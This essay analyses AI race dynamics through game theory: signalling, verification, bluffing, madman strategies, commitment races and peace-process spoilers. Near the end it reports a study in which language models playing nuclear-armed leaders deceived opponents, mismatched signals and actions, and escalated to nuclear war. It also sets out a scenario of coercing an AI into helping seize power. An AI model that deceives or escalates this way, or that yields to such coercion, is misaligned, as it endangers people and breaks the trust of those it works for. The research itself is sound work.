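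Under its old pledge, Anthropic resembled the contender whose strong reasons not to race are common knowledge. Rivals who believed the pledge had one fewer reason to fear being overtaken. But the pledge also meant that Anthropic might hold back while someone else raced, which is the danger that drives defensive racing. A company that expects its rivals to continue regardless has an obvious reason to drop such a promise, even if its ambitions haven't grown.

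The new condition depends on how close competitors are, not on what they want, so a careful rival just behind would prevent a pause as effectively as a reckless one. In this respect the policy fits RAND's model better than Baliga and Sjöström's, since it would lead to racing even if everyone knew that no contender was aggressive.

The condition would also work badly as a general rule, because at most one company can have a significant lead over all the others. If every company adopted it, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. A leader that did pause would have to start again once its competitors had closed most of the gap, so a six-month lead would allow a pause of at most about six months, unless the others slowed down too.

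Rivals can't learn much about Anthropic's aims from the change. A company that races only in self-defence would want this condition, but so would one that intended to win and wanted to seem reluctant. The two would behave alike while the race stayed close, and would differ only if either gained a clear lead and had to decide whether to use it to pause.

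## How contenders can learn what a rival wants

Rivals would have little reason to believe a contender that says it is racing only in self-defence. Every contender, peaceful or aggressive, does better if its rivals hold back, so each will say whatever makes that most likely. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because they require no sacrifice from the sender and bind nobody. Baliga and Sjöström count an arms control treaty as cheap talk too if no authority can enforce it.

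### How free messages can still help

Baliga and Sjöström's model of contagious fear nevertheless has an equilibrium in which cheap talk prevents most races. Each contender announces "Hawk" or "Dove" before deciding whether to race. But admitting toughness would make the rival arm, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that any equilibrium in which tough contenders say Hawk and all others say Dove ends in a race.

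The version that works divides contenders into three groups according to what racing costs them.

- **Very tough** contenders have the lowest costs. They say Dove and then race anyway.
- **Fairly tough** contenders have slightly higher costs, and they say Hawk.
- **Normal** contenders have the highest costs. They say Dove, and race only if the rival says Hawk.

If both say Hawk, both hold back, since each has shown that it isn't a contender that always races. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both race. If both say Dove, normal contenders hold back and very tough ones race.

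A fairly tough contender says Hawk because it cares most about matching its rival's action. Saying Hawk provokes more races, but it removes all doubt about what the rival will do. The other two groups mainly want the rival to hold back, and saying Dove achieves that more often.

The announcements also interrupt the contagion, which spreads from the most aggressive contenders to the next most aggressive. Once the fairly tough contenders have identified themselves, a contender that says Dove must be either very tough or normal. Racing costs normal contenders so much that a small risk of meeting a very tough rival does not frighten them into it.

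This requires that few contenders always race. Baliga and Sjöström show that the probability that contenders hold back approaches certainty as the gain from racing alone shrinks toward zero. The table applies their equations to costs spread evenly between 0 and 19, with a loss of 20 for holding back while the rival races. Without messages, everyone in these examples would race.

| Gain from racing alone | Always race | Say Dove, then race | Say Hawk | Chance that both hold back |
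|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 32% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 21% | 2% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 9% | 0.6% | 83% |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 3% | 0.2% | 94% |

Talk helps in every row, but the chance of a race gets close to zero only when about one contender in 19,000 would always race, and nobody could be that sure of a rival. The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and another in which both contenders hold back only about half the time, and it gives no reason to expect the best equilibrium.

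Talk does not expose the aggressor either. Contenders that always race would never reveal themselves, so in any equilibrium where a race is not certain, they must sometimes race unopposed. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one and which Hitler never meant to respect. A risk-neutral power that expects to gain 3,000 units by racing alone would likewise say Dove to hide its intentions.

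### What build-ups and concessions reveal

An action is better evidence of what a contender wants when one type of contender would lose more by taking it than another would. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) models states that are unsure what the other wants and how much the other fears them. Some states are greedy and others seek only security. Kydd shows that a military build-up should raise a rival's fear even if the rival has no psychological bias.

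Suppose a contender thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is greedy, that greedy rivals always build, and that half of the others build out of fear. After seeing a build-up, the contender should raise its estimate to 33%. The power with logarithmic utility starts to race at 29%, so it would now race, even though two-thirds of the rivals that build are only afraid.

In this example, a rival that doesn't build must be a security seeker. Kydd finds that weak states, and those that would suffer heavily from racing and war, are especially likely to show their intentions this way. Unfortunately, restraint would reassure the others most if it came from a strong contender that could race with little sacrifice.

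Kydd published a later model in 2000 to work out how large a gesture has to be. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe and test this model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two states choose twice whether to cooperate or defect, and the stakes can differ between rounds. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other. For a greedy state, these two payoffs are swapped. Either type loses 1 if the other exploits it, and both get 0 if both defect.

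Cooperating in the first round distinguishes a trustworthy state from a greedy one if the first-round stakes are in a middle range. If they are too low, a greedy state will cooperate to exploit its rival later. If they are too high, a trustworthy state won't risk cooperating. Suppose each state has a probability t of being trustworthy, where t is below one half. With these payoffs, the first-round stakes must then be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times the second-round stakes.

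| Chance that the rival is trustworthy | Lowest stakes that expose a greedy state | Highest stakes a trustworthy state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 33% | 67% | 200% |

Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other no matter how little they trust each other at first, since some suitable level of stakes always exists. But at 5% trust, the states would have to get the stakes almost exactly right. Contenders are unlikely to manage that if they can't agree on what a data centre or a month's delay is worth.

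### Reassurance in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, the computer paired two players and gave each either trustworthy or greedy payoffs, worth up to $1 in the second round. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned $0.50 if they were right.

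The results were in the direction Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes but nearly 85% at the highest, and their partners gave more weight to signals sent at higher stakes. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

However, trustworthy pairs cooperated much less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that they always cooperate in the second round. In the experiment, the rate peaked at just over 40% for all levels of trust combined, and at 54% when trust was high. When trust was low, 60% to 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at medium stakes.

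Some of this was needless pessimism. Trustworthy players defected 43% of the time even when a first-round offer would have been worthwhile. Those who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that risk aversion may have contributed, and that students playing for small sums may be less rational than policymakers, in which case governments would do better.

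Still, the experiment was easier than diplomacy in that players knew the exact odds, saw each other's moves perfectly and could lose only pocket money. A contender that relies on one well-chosen concession to show its intentions should expect a good chance of failure.

### When contenders misread each other

Signals work less well if contenders can misread them. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish doubt about a rival's type from misperceiving the rival's action and from not knowing what the rival saw.

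In one model, two contenders take turns moving first, and the second mover sometimes mistakes restraint for aggression. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each, conflict is worth 0, and holding back against an aggressor is worth −1. Each initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is always aggressive. Peaceful moves look aggressive 5% of the time.

A single mistake at the start raises the observer's suspicion from 10% to 69%, so it retaliates. If the mistake is private, the observer's peaceful rival sees the retaliation without knowing its cause, and the rival's own suspicion reaches 53%. In this example, a first mover turns aggressive when its suspicion exceeds 47%, so the two remain in conflict permanently, although both wanted peace.

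If both can see the mistake, the rival understands why the other side retaliated and keeps making peaceful moves until the other side reads one correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful contenders then reach lasting peace with certainty.

In another version of the model, contenders remember only the latest move. They eventually try peace again, because after enough periods in which an accident could have started the conflict, the conflict is only weak evidence of who is truly hostile. With a 5% error rate, they try again every 3 periods, and at least one side is aggressive about 10% of the time. With a 1% error rate, they wait 12 periods, and aggression falls only to 6%. At 0.1%, they wait 118 periods, and aggression hardly falls further. Each error does more damage when errors are rare, because an apparently hostile act is then stronger evidence of real hostility.

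The contenders in this model care only about the current period, so one that also considered the future might make a peaceful gesture sooner. The difference between private and public errors still matters when designing inspections. An inspectorate should give all sides the same findings and tell all of them when it has made a mistake, because a confidential correction would leave the other side unsure what its rival had been told.

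### A choice that reveals attitude to risk

Contenders can also learn about a rival's preferences by offering it a choice and seeing which option it takes. Economists call this screening. Suppose five equal contenders would otherwise race for 10,000 units. Four of them offer the fifth a choice between 2,000 units for sure and a gamble with a 50% chance of 6,000 units and a 50% chance of 1 unit.

| Contender | Value of the sure 2,000 | Value of the gamble, in sure units | Least it will accept instead of racing |
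|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2,000 | 77 | 6.3 |
| Linear | 2,000 | 3,000.5 | 2,000.8 |

The logarithmic contender takes the sure 2,000 units because it values the gamble at only 77. The linear contender takes the gamble because the sure amount would give it about 1,000 fewer units on average. Neither gains by imitating the other, so a rival can learn more from the choice than from a statement.

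This leaves the other four contenders worse off. If they divide the remainder equally, each gets either 1,000 units or about 2,500, a gamble that a logarithmic contender values as much as a certain 1,581. Each would have kept 2,000 if the fifth had taken the sure amount. The menu also fails in a two-way race at even odds, where a linear contender needs 5,000.5 units and would reject both options.

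More importantly, a contender's choice from the menu shows how it treats risk, not how much it ultimately wants. An expansionist with logarithmic utility would honestly choose the sure 2,000 units and then reinvest them. A contender that wanted control might also prefer the sure amount, because losing the gamble would leave it too weak to try again.

Even a linear expansionist might imitate a cautious contender if it is patient. Suppose the others treat anyone who gambles as dangerous and cap its growth at 15% a year, while leaving those who take the sure 2,000 units free to grow at 27%. The sure amount is 1,000 units less than the gamble's average payoff, but an expansionist that takes it makes up the difference in about four years. After ten, it has about 21,800 units, compared with an average of 12,100 if it had gambled and accepted the cap.

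The others can remove this incentive by applying the same growth limits to everyone, whatever each one chooses from the menu. The choices would still help them divide resources efficiently, but they couldn't use those choices to decide whom to watch.

### Checking conduct instead of motives

Members of a settlement need to know less about a rival's values if they can check what it does. In the 10,000-unit model, both cautious and risk-neutral powers had much less reason to race when a rival could detect the racing and respond at once. Detection also still works if a contender's leaders or preferences change.

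Training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides their task in two. For declared computing, they would check that models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models have the required properties. They would also look for undeclared computing in known and hidden data centres. Security features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but states might have to replace chips that lack them.

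Inspectors could exempt data centres that have too few chips, or the wrong kind, for large training runs, as Scher and Thiergart propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But developers could get around this by combining many small clusters to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement that would require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. The institute's later *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also addresses the problem of hidden networks.

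By late 2026, most of this was still only proposed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urged the United States to speed up work on verification technology. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, were still exploring what the two countries could check together.

In September the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and Washington proposed that they notify each other of certain security incidents, according to the Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Neither step gives either country access to the other's training runs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies during training. But the analyst Poe Zhao told the newspaper that the United States had not yet made this a regulation,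 and that Chinese rules gave outside evaluators no such continuing role.

Politics may be as big an obstacle as technology. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They couldn't agree, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* uses the episode to show that inspections also create opportunities for spying. The article argues that each improvement in assurance about AI may expose more secrets, and that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to accept any monitoring.

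The contender that others most need to check may therefore be the one that refuses to be checked. Its refusal is some evidence of ambition, but a cautious contender might also refuse to protect its secrets.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Inspections may also reveal how capable each rival is, which can encourage recklessness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that can gain speed by giving up safety. The winner deploys the technology, and the less safety it has kept, the more likely a disaster that harms both states.

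When states learn each other's capabilities, those that discover a large gap compete less, while those that find they are nearly level cut corners on safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer overall when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a preliminary draft hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an example in which capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. Public information becomes the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness exceeds about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65% chance of winning. It is unknown whether a real AI race would be more decisive than that.

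The draft also covers the extreme case in which the better performer always wins. If losing is as bad as a disaster, a state that knows its capability lead is 0.1 keeps only 10% of the possible safety, so its risk of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 0.5, the risk is 50%.

An agreement can reduce this danger by checking the size and purpose of training runs without publishing how well the resulting models perform. It can also make losing less bad. Suppose the winner must leave the loser a tenth of the 10,000 units, and a disaster would leave each side with 1 unit. If both contenders value units logarithmically, a leader ahead by 0.1 now keeps about 41% of the possible safety instead of 10%. If both value them linearly, the leader keeps only 11%, because a linear contender values a tenth of the units only a tenth as much as all of them.

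## Pretending to be reckless

A cautious contender has a reason to hide its caution. In the 10,000-unit model, if it convinces an equally strong, cautious rival that its own utility is linear, it gets about 86% of the total under the Nash solution instead of half, so the lie gains it about 3,600 units.

The lie is less attractive than it sounds because the liar really is cautious. On the logarithmic scale, going from 5,000 units to 8,620 adds only 0.24, while ending up in a race subtracts 1.70. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of causing a race is below about 12%. With a million units to divide, the limit falls to about 9%, so abundance makes bluffing slightly less tempting.

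Two bluffers can easily exceed that limit. If both demand 86%, their claims add up to 17,240 units, and if neither retreats they end up in a race that each values at only 100. At even odds, contenders that pretend to be risk-neutral can retreat to an equal split without admitting that they lied, but those that pretend to be risk-acceptant can't, because each has to insist on more than half.

### The uses of madness

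In *Discourses on Livy*, Machiavelli wrote that it can be wise to simulate madness. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) traces the modern version to a 1959 lecture by the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who threatens a war that would be terrible for both sides. Nobody would believe the threat from a sane blackmailer, but a "convincingly mad" one might succeed. He could seem to have abnormal payoffs, such as complete indifference to the costs of war, or seem so unpredictable that his victim thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything".

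Even a 1% risk of disaster can win a large concession from a cautious victim. Suppose a power with logarithmic utility holds 5,000 units and believes that refusing a demand carries a 1% risk of a disaster that would leave it with 1 unit. It should give up as much as about 410 units to remove that risk, whereas a power with linear utility should give up only about 50. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice.

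Thomas Schelling generalised the point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he wrote that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations". This idea, often called the rationality of irrationality, covers several different tactics. A contender can feign preferences, for example by claiming to value the tenth galaxy as much as the first. It can feign an inability to calculate, by acting as if rage might overrule its judgement. Or it can actually give up the choice, perhaps by handing the decision to a machine. Feigning works only while it fools the rival, but a real commitment can work even if everyone knows the contender is sane.

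### Imitating the stubborn few

Pretending to be reckless can work only if some contenders really are reckless, since otherwise nobody would believe the bluff. In Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's well-known bargaining model from 2000, there is a small chance that a bargainer is a stubborn type who never lowers a demand. Ordinary bargainers can profit by imitating that type, and each may hold out in the hope that the other gives in first. Acharya and Grillo's *War with Crazy Types* (2015) applies a similar idea to war. Their crazy player makes unreasonable offers and always picks the most aggressive option. McManus reports their finding that a rational leader can sometimes do better by pretending to be crazy.

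The 10,000-unit model shows how common bluffing can be before a rival stops conceding. Suppose 5% of contenders are stubborn: they demand 86% and race if they don't get it. Risk-neutral contenders are less extreme and would accept 51% rather than race. An ordinary contender that demands 86% is bluffing, and it accepts an equal split if its rival refuses. For a cautious rival, conceding is worth 3.14, refusing a bluffer is worth 3.70 and refusing a stubborn contender is worth 2, so it should concede only if it thinks the demand is at least 33% likely to be sincere.

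If 5% of contenders are stubborn, about one in nine of the others can bluff before the rival stops conceding. At that point two-thirds of the demands are false and still succeed. But a bluffer that loses nothing when caught has no reason to hold back, so all the ordinary contenders will bluff. The chance that a demand is sincere then drops to 5%, rivals refuse every demand, and the stubborn 5% race. The bluffers end up with the half they would have got anyway, and their main effect is to make sincere demands harder to recognise.

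### Leaders whom others thought mad

Richard Nixon reportedly told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, expecting Moscow to notice and hoping the Soviets would press Hanoi to settle. No such settlement followed. According to McManus, political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded that Nixon, Nikita Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders all failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats.

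A few famous failures are weak evidence about the average case. McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness, in what she describes as the first large statistical test of the theory. After finding a coding error, McManus (2020) published corrected results covering 62,384 yearly observations of pairs of leaders and 759 military disputes.

Leaders with strong reputations for madness were much more likely to face a challenge. In an average year, the chance that a leader started a military dispute with a given other leader was about 0.7%. For a target otherwise facing that risk, the estimates imply a chance of about 1.1% with a slight reputation for madness and about 6% with a strong one. The result for strong reputations held in nearly all of McManus's checks. Still, newspapers may call leaders mad because their countries are already heading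 for a confrontation, and many of the most influential observations involve Saddam Hussein.

In the second test, McManus examined whether targets fought back once a dispute had begun. They did so in 42% of disputes, and the estimates imply about 59% for an average dispute in which the challenger had a strong reputation for madness. This result is much shakier, because only about 14 of the 759 disputes had such a challenger and the effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years. A slight reputation for madness seemed to help challengers that held less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military power.

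Experiments give the theory a little more support. Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?* and found that seeming mad gives leaders limited advantages against foreign adversaries but harms them significantly at home.

### Why a madman's promises fail

McManus argues that the record is poor because a threat works only if it comes with a promise. Someone who says "one more step and I shoot" must also convince the other person that stopping will prevent the shot. In the blackmail example, the cautious power pays 410 units because it thinks payment removes the 1% risk. If it thinks payment only halves the risk, it should pay about 210. If payment leaves the risk unchanged, the cautious power should pay nothing.

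The kind of madness therefore matters, and in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* McManus distinguishes four, with a historical case for each.

| How opponents see the leader | On one issue or when provoked | On everything |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates, but has extreme preferences | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland | Harmful: Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush |
| Doesn't always calculate | Possibly helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin | Harmful: Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan |

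In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, was certain that refusing Hitler the Sudetenland would mean war, and he believed Hitler's assurance that it was his last territorial ambition in Europe. Together, these beliefs made giving in look sensible. In the Berlin crisis two decades later, British officials feared that Khrushchev might lash out if provoked and were ready to make concessions. But Dwight Eisenhower considered Berlin so important that he was willing to run the risk.

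McManus presents these cases as a check that the theory is plausible, and one case of each kind can't show more than that. But the Sudetenland case is instructive. The lie that mattered most was Hitler's claim to have limits, because British officials already believed he would fight and needed a reason to think he would stop.

A contender that pretends to value all resources linearly claims an extreme preference about everything. Its rivals may well respond as they would to a real expansionist, with inspections, growth limits or a race of their own. Pretending to be obsessed with one region of space or one technology would be safer and probably harder to expose.

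Even a successful bluff can weaken the settlement, because the bluffer may take so much that a previously contented partner has a reason to cheat. A cautious power left with 14% of the pie has 1,380 units, worth 3.14 to it. Racing alone with an 80% chance of winning is worth 3.2, so the cautious power would break the agreement unless it expected the other side to notice in time.

### Giving up the choice

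Schelling's strategic moves don't require a player to pretend. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) model them with two players who each hold part of a territory. Either player can claim more but can't withdraw the claim afterwards. If both make claims, they fight. If only one does, the other must concede or fight.

The best claim is the largest one the other side would concede. Against a power with logarithmic utility at even odds, that is 9,900 of the 10,000 units, so really committing to that claim gains more than pretending to have linear utility. But the same reasoning applies to both sides. A power that expects its rival to commit gets 100 units if it concedes and values a race at 100 units too, so it loses nothing by committing as well. Unless making a commitment has a downside of its own, each power should make one, and they race when they could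 have had 5,000 units each.

Making the race more dangerous doesn't necessarily deter them. Baliga and Sjöström find that when conflict becomes somewhat more damaging, players will concede more to avoid it, which makes challenging them more tempting. Challenges become less likely only when conflict would be very damaging. They also describe a result by Ellingsen and Miettinen that when commitments are easy to make but sometimes fail to take hold, both sides try to commit to demanding everything.

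In 2019, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo coined the term "commitment races" for the resulting hurry. The first to commit gets the most, so each contender has reason to commit before it has thought carefully or learned what the others are doing. This is especially worrying with AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves quickly and in ways that people can't.

Delegation is a milder way to give up a choice. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a player can gain by handing the decision to an agent that minds conflict less. If a cautious power lets a risk-neutral AI bargain for it, the least it will accept rises from 100 units to about 5,000, so a rival can no longer demand 9,900. This seems sensible for one power, but if both do it, they lose the huge surplus created by their caution, and slight overconfidence on both sides is enough to rule out a deal.

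Handing retaliation over to automated systems adds further risk. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people then have less control. That reduced control also makes an error harder to stop.

### Language models with nuclear weapons

Payne tested how AI models bluff and threaten. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The signal and the action didn't have to match. The simulation sometimes replaced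 an action with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

| Model | Signals that matched actions | Wins against other models | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 6 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 4 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

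Payne calls Gemini "The Madman". It described its unpredictability as a strategic asset and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. It also won least often. Opponents rated its recent signals "not credible" 21% of the time, compared with 8% or 9% for the other models.

Claude did better by deceiving more selectively. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time, and its opponents never adapted. GPT-5.2 benefited from seeming harmless. In one game with a deadline, it built a record of restraint over 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

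Threats mostly failed. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could observe, and after 18% of those that involved using nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

These results fit McManus's doubts about madness but only weakly support them. Each model played only twelve games, and the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the madman behaviour was part of the role. Every game also produced a winner, whereas a settlement is meant to ensure that nobody has to lose. The models' refusal to concede is more worrying, because bluffing between agents that never back down ends in the race both wanted to avoid. Developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

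GPT-5.2 looked almost pacifist until it faced certain defeat by a deadline. A contender that has been restrained for years could also change its behaviour once it believes a rival is about to finish the decisive AI system. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

### Threatening a cautious AI

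Ellsberg's blackmailer does best against a victim who is terrified of losing everything, and Forethought proposes to build AIs that fit this description. Someone could secretly tell such an AI to help them seize power, and threaten to destroy its data centres if it refuses. The AI might comply, because it wants above all to avoid ending up with nothing.

A defender of the proposal can reply that the developers can make a better threat because they watch the AI closely, control its pay and have a record of doing what they say. The attacker may be unable to tell whether the AI helped, and the message might be a test. The AI cares how much its own choice changes the chance of a disaster that nobody repairs.

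Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of striking if the AI refuses and a 5% chance if it helps. The developers would fail to repair the damage 20% of the time if the AI had reported the threat, and 90% of the time if it had helped the attacker. Refusing then carries a 2% risk of unrepaired damage (10% × 20%) and helping carries a 4.5% risk (5% × 90%), so the AI should refuse.

This works only if someone can repair the damage. An attacker could threaten something irreversible, such as launching into space large numbers of an object that the AI hates and then destroying the Earth. If repair is impossible, the AI should help as long as helping makes the attack any less likely, even if only from 0.2% to 0.1%. Developers could respond by paying AIs to report threats, by testing them often with fake ones, or by making small threats of their own, though it is unclear whether they would consider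 that last option ethical. They might also keep the AI's values secret so that an attacker wouldn't know what to threaten.

Caution about money also gives less protection if the AI thinks that only victory in an all-out war can prevent the disaster. Extra resources are then nearly worthless to it until it has enough to win, when they become very valuable, so it may compete like a contender that wants everything. An AI that can insure itself in other ways seems unlikely to believe this, but it might come to in a race for total control.

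Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* raises a broader version of the problem, in which one group could extract resources from another by threatening to create something the other finds terrible, such as animal suffering on a vast scale. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, and so could lose most of what they own to those who do. Forethought is unsure whether everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented threats, or whether such a system would be stable.

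### Answering a contender that may be bluffing

The simplest response is to refuse demands that rest on unverified recklessness. In the example where 5% of contenders are stubborn, a cautious power that always refuses can expect a result worth about 4,100 units to it, compared with 1,380 if it always concedes. Refusing remains better until about a third of the demands are sincere. However, it leads to a race whenever the rival really is stubborn, and the average doesn't show how bad that outcome is.

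If a rival with even odds of winning claims to be risk-neutral, the cautious power can refuse and still offer it 51%. A truly risk-neutral rival prefers that to racing, and a bluffer gains only 100 units from its lie. This approach requires a much larger concession when the rival is the favourite, because a bluffer with a 70% chance of winning would get more than 70% of the total.

The cautious power could also discourage a false claim by offering its rival a version of the earlier menu that works at even odds. The rival could choose between an ordinary half and a gamble with a 90% chance of 5,600 units and a 10% chance of 1 unit. A linear contender values the gamble at 5,040 units, so it would accept. A logarithmic one values it at about 2,360, so it would rather admit the truth and take the half. If the rival gambles, the cautious power would keep either 4,400 units or almost everything.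 It values that prospect at about 4,780 units, only about 220 less than an equal split.

If a contender really is reckless and loses the draw, it has almost nothing and an even chance of winning a race, so it will break the agreement unless someone can stop it. The test is also of little use with other kinds of contender. One that wants only total control would reject the gamble, and a leader who may be unable to calculate could choose anything.

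A contender could go further and bind itself never to yield to threats. If rivals believe this, they gain nothing by bluffing. But the commitment is also a strategic move, and it leads to disaster if a rival is stubborn, or is equally rigid and has a different idea of a fair share. The contender would also have to define a threat carefully. A risk-neutral favourite that asks for 70% because it expects to win 70% by racing is only describing its alternative to a deal, while one that promises to destroy everything unless it gets 70% is creating a danger so that it can demand a share for removing it. If the contender treated both demands as blackmail, it would start a race with a rival that had been telling the truth.

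## How peace processes have dealt with spoilers

When a party obstructs a peace agreement in a civil war, mediators must likewise judge whether it is holding out for better terms or doesn't want any agreement. Some of their wrong guesses came shortly before the worst massacres of the 1990s, so their record is useful evidence on what a settlement can do about a contender that works against it.

*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 1997) introduced the term "spoiler" to the study of civil wars. Spoilers are leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their "power, worldview, and interests", and who use violence to undermine it. They exist only once at least two of the warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact. Stedman argued that some parties sign in bad faith, against scholars who thought that parties break agreements only out of fear and that outside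 guarantees would therefore be enough to reassure them. He tested his ideas on five episodes from the early 1990s, in the original article and in a slightly different version published in 2000.

An inside spoiler signs the agreement but fails to do what it promised. It usually works by stealth, complying enough to look sincere while keeping the forces it would need for a new war. An outside spoiler stays out of the agreement, or the signatories exclude it. It tends to use open violence, such as murdering moderates or timing massacres to coincide with progress in the talks.

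*Peace Building and Spoilers* (Newman and Richmond, 2006) uses a wider definition that also covers groups that hinder or delay a settlement without violence. This definition fits a race to build AI better, because a party to a settlement could undermine it just by training a model in secret.

### Limited, greedy and total spoilers

Stedman sorts spoilers mainly by their goals. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, although it may make great sacrifices to get it. A total spoiler wants all power for itself, and its aims never change, so any peace it signs is a tactical move. A greedy spoiler's goals grow when pursuing them is easy and safe, and shrink when it is hard and dangerous.

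These types fit loosely into the 10,000-unit model. Suppose a limited spoiler gets no value from fewer than 1,000 units and no extra value from more. A greedy spoiler values each unit equally, and a total spoiler values only complete control. The table shows the least that each would accept instead of racing.

| Type | 50% chance of winning | 20% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
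| Greedy | about 5,000 | about 2,000 | about 500 |
| Total | everything | everything | everything |

A limited spoiler demands the same amount whatever its chance of winning, so the others gain little by weakening it and should meet its demands if they can. A greedy spoiler demands more when it is more likely to win, so weakening it reduces what it will settle for. No offer will satisfy a total spoiler, so weakening it makes it less likely to win but no more willing to settle.

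Spoiler types correspond only roughly to utility curves. A cautious expansionist with logarithmic utility also behaves like a greedy spoiler, because it too demands more as its odds of winning improve. A contender that raises its demands as it gets stronger is therefore not necessarily risk-neutral.

Stedman also asks whether the leader or the followers are behind the spoiling. If it is the leader, replacing him may change the party's type. Zimbabwe's civil war, for example, could be settled only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as head of the government. If it is the followers, a leader who wants peace may hold back for fear that his own side will attack him.

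### Paying, persuading and forcing

Stedman uses the term "custodians" for the outsiders who oversee a peace agreement, usually the United Nations or a group of foreign governments. He divides their methods into three strategies.

Inducement means giving the spoiler what it wants. It may want protection because it is afraid, a larger share because it thinks the terms are unfair, or recognition that its cause was just. Stedman recommends inducement for limited spoilers if the other parties can accept the demand. He suspects that custodians often default to it without considering whether it suits the spoiler.

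Socialisation means setting rules of acceptable behaviour, rewarding or punishing the spoiler for how well it follows them, and trying to persuade it that they are worth following. Stedman recommends doing this over a long period with greedy spoilers. Rewards alone would encourage them to ask for more, but punishment alone would not address the genuine security needs that even a greedy party has.

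Coercion sometimes means military force, such as NATO's air strikes against the Bosnian Serbs in 1995. Two milder forms were more common in the peace processes of the 1990s. In the "departing train" strategy, custodians declare the spoiler's demands illegitimate and continue the process without it towards a fixed date, usually election day. The spoiler can still join before then. In the withdrawal strategy, custodians threaten to withdraw their peacekeepers and support from the country.

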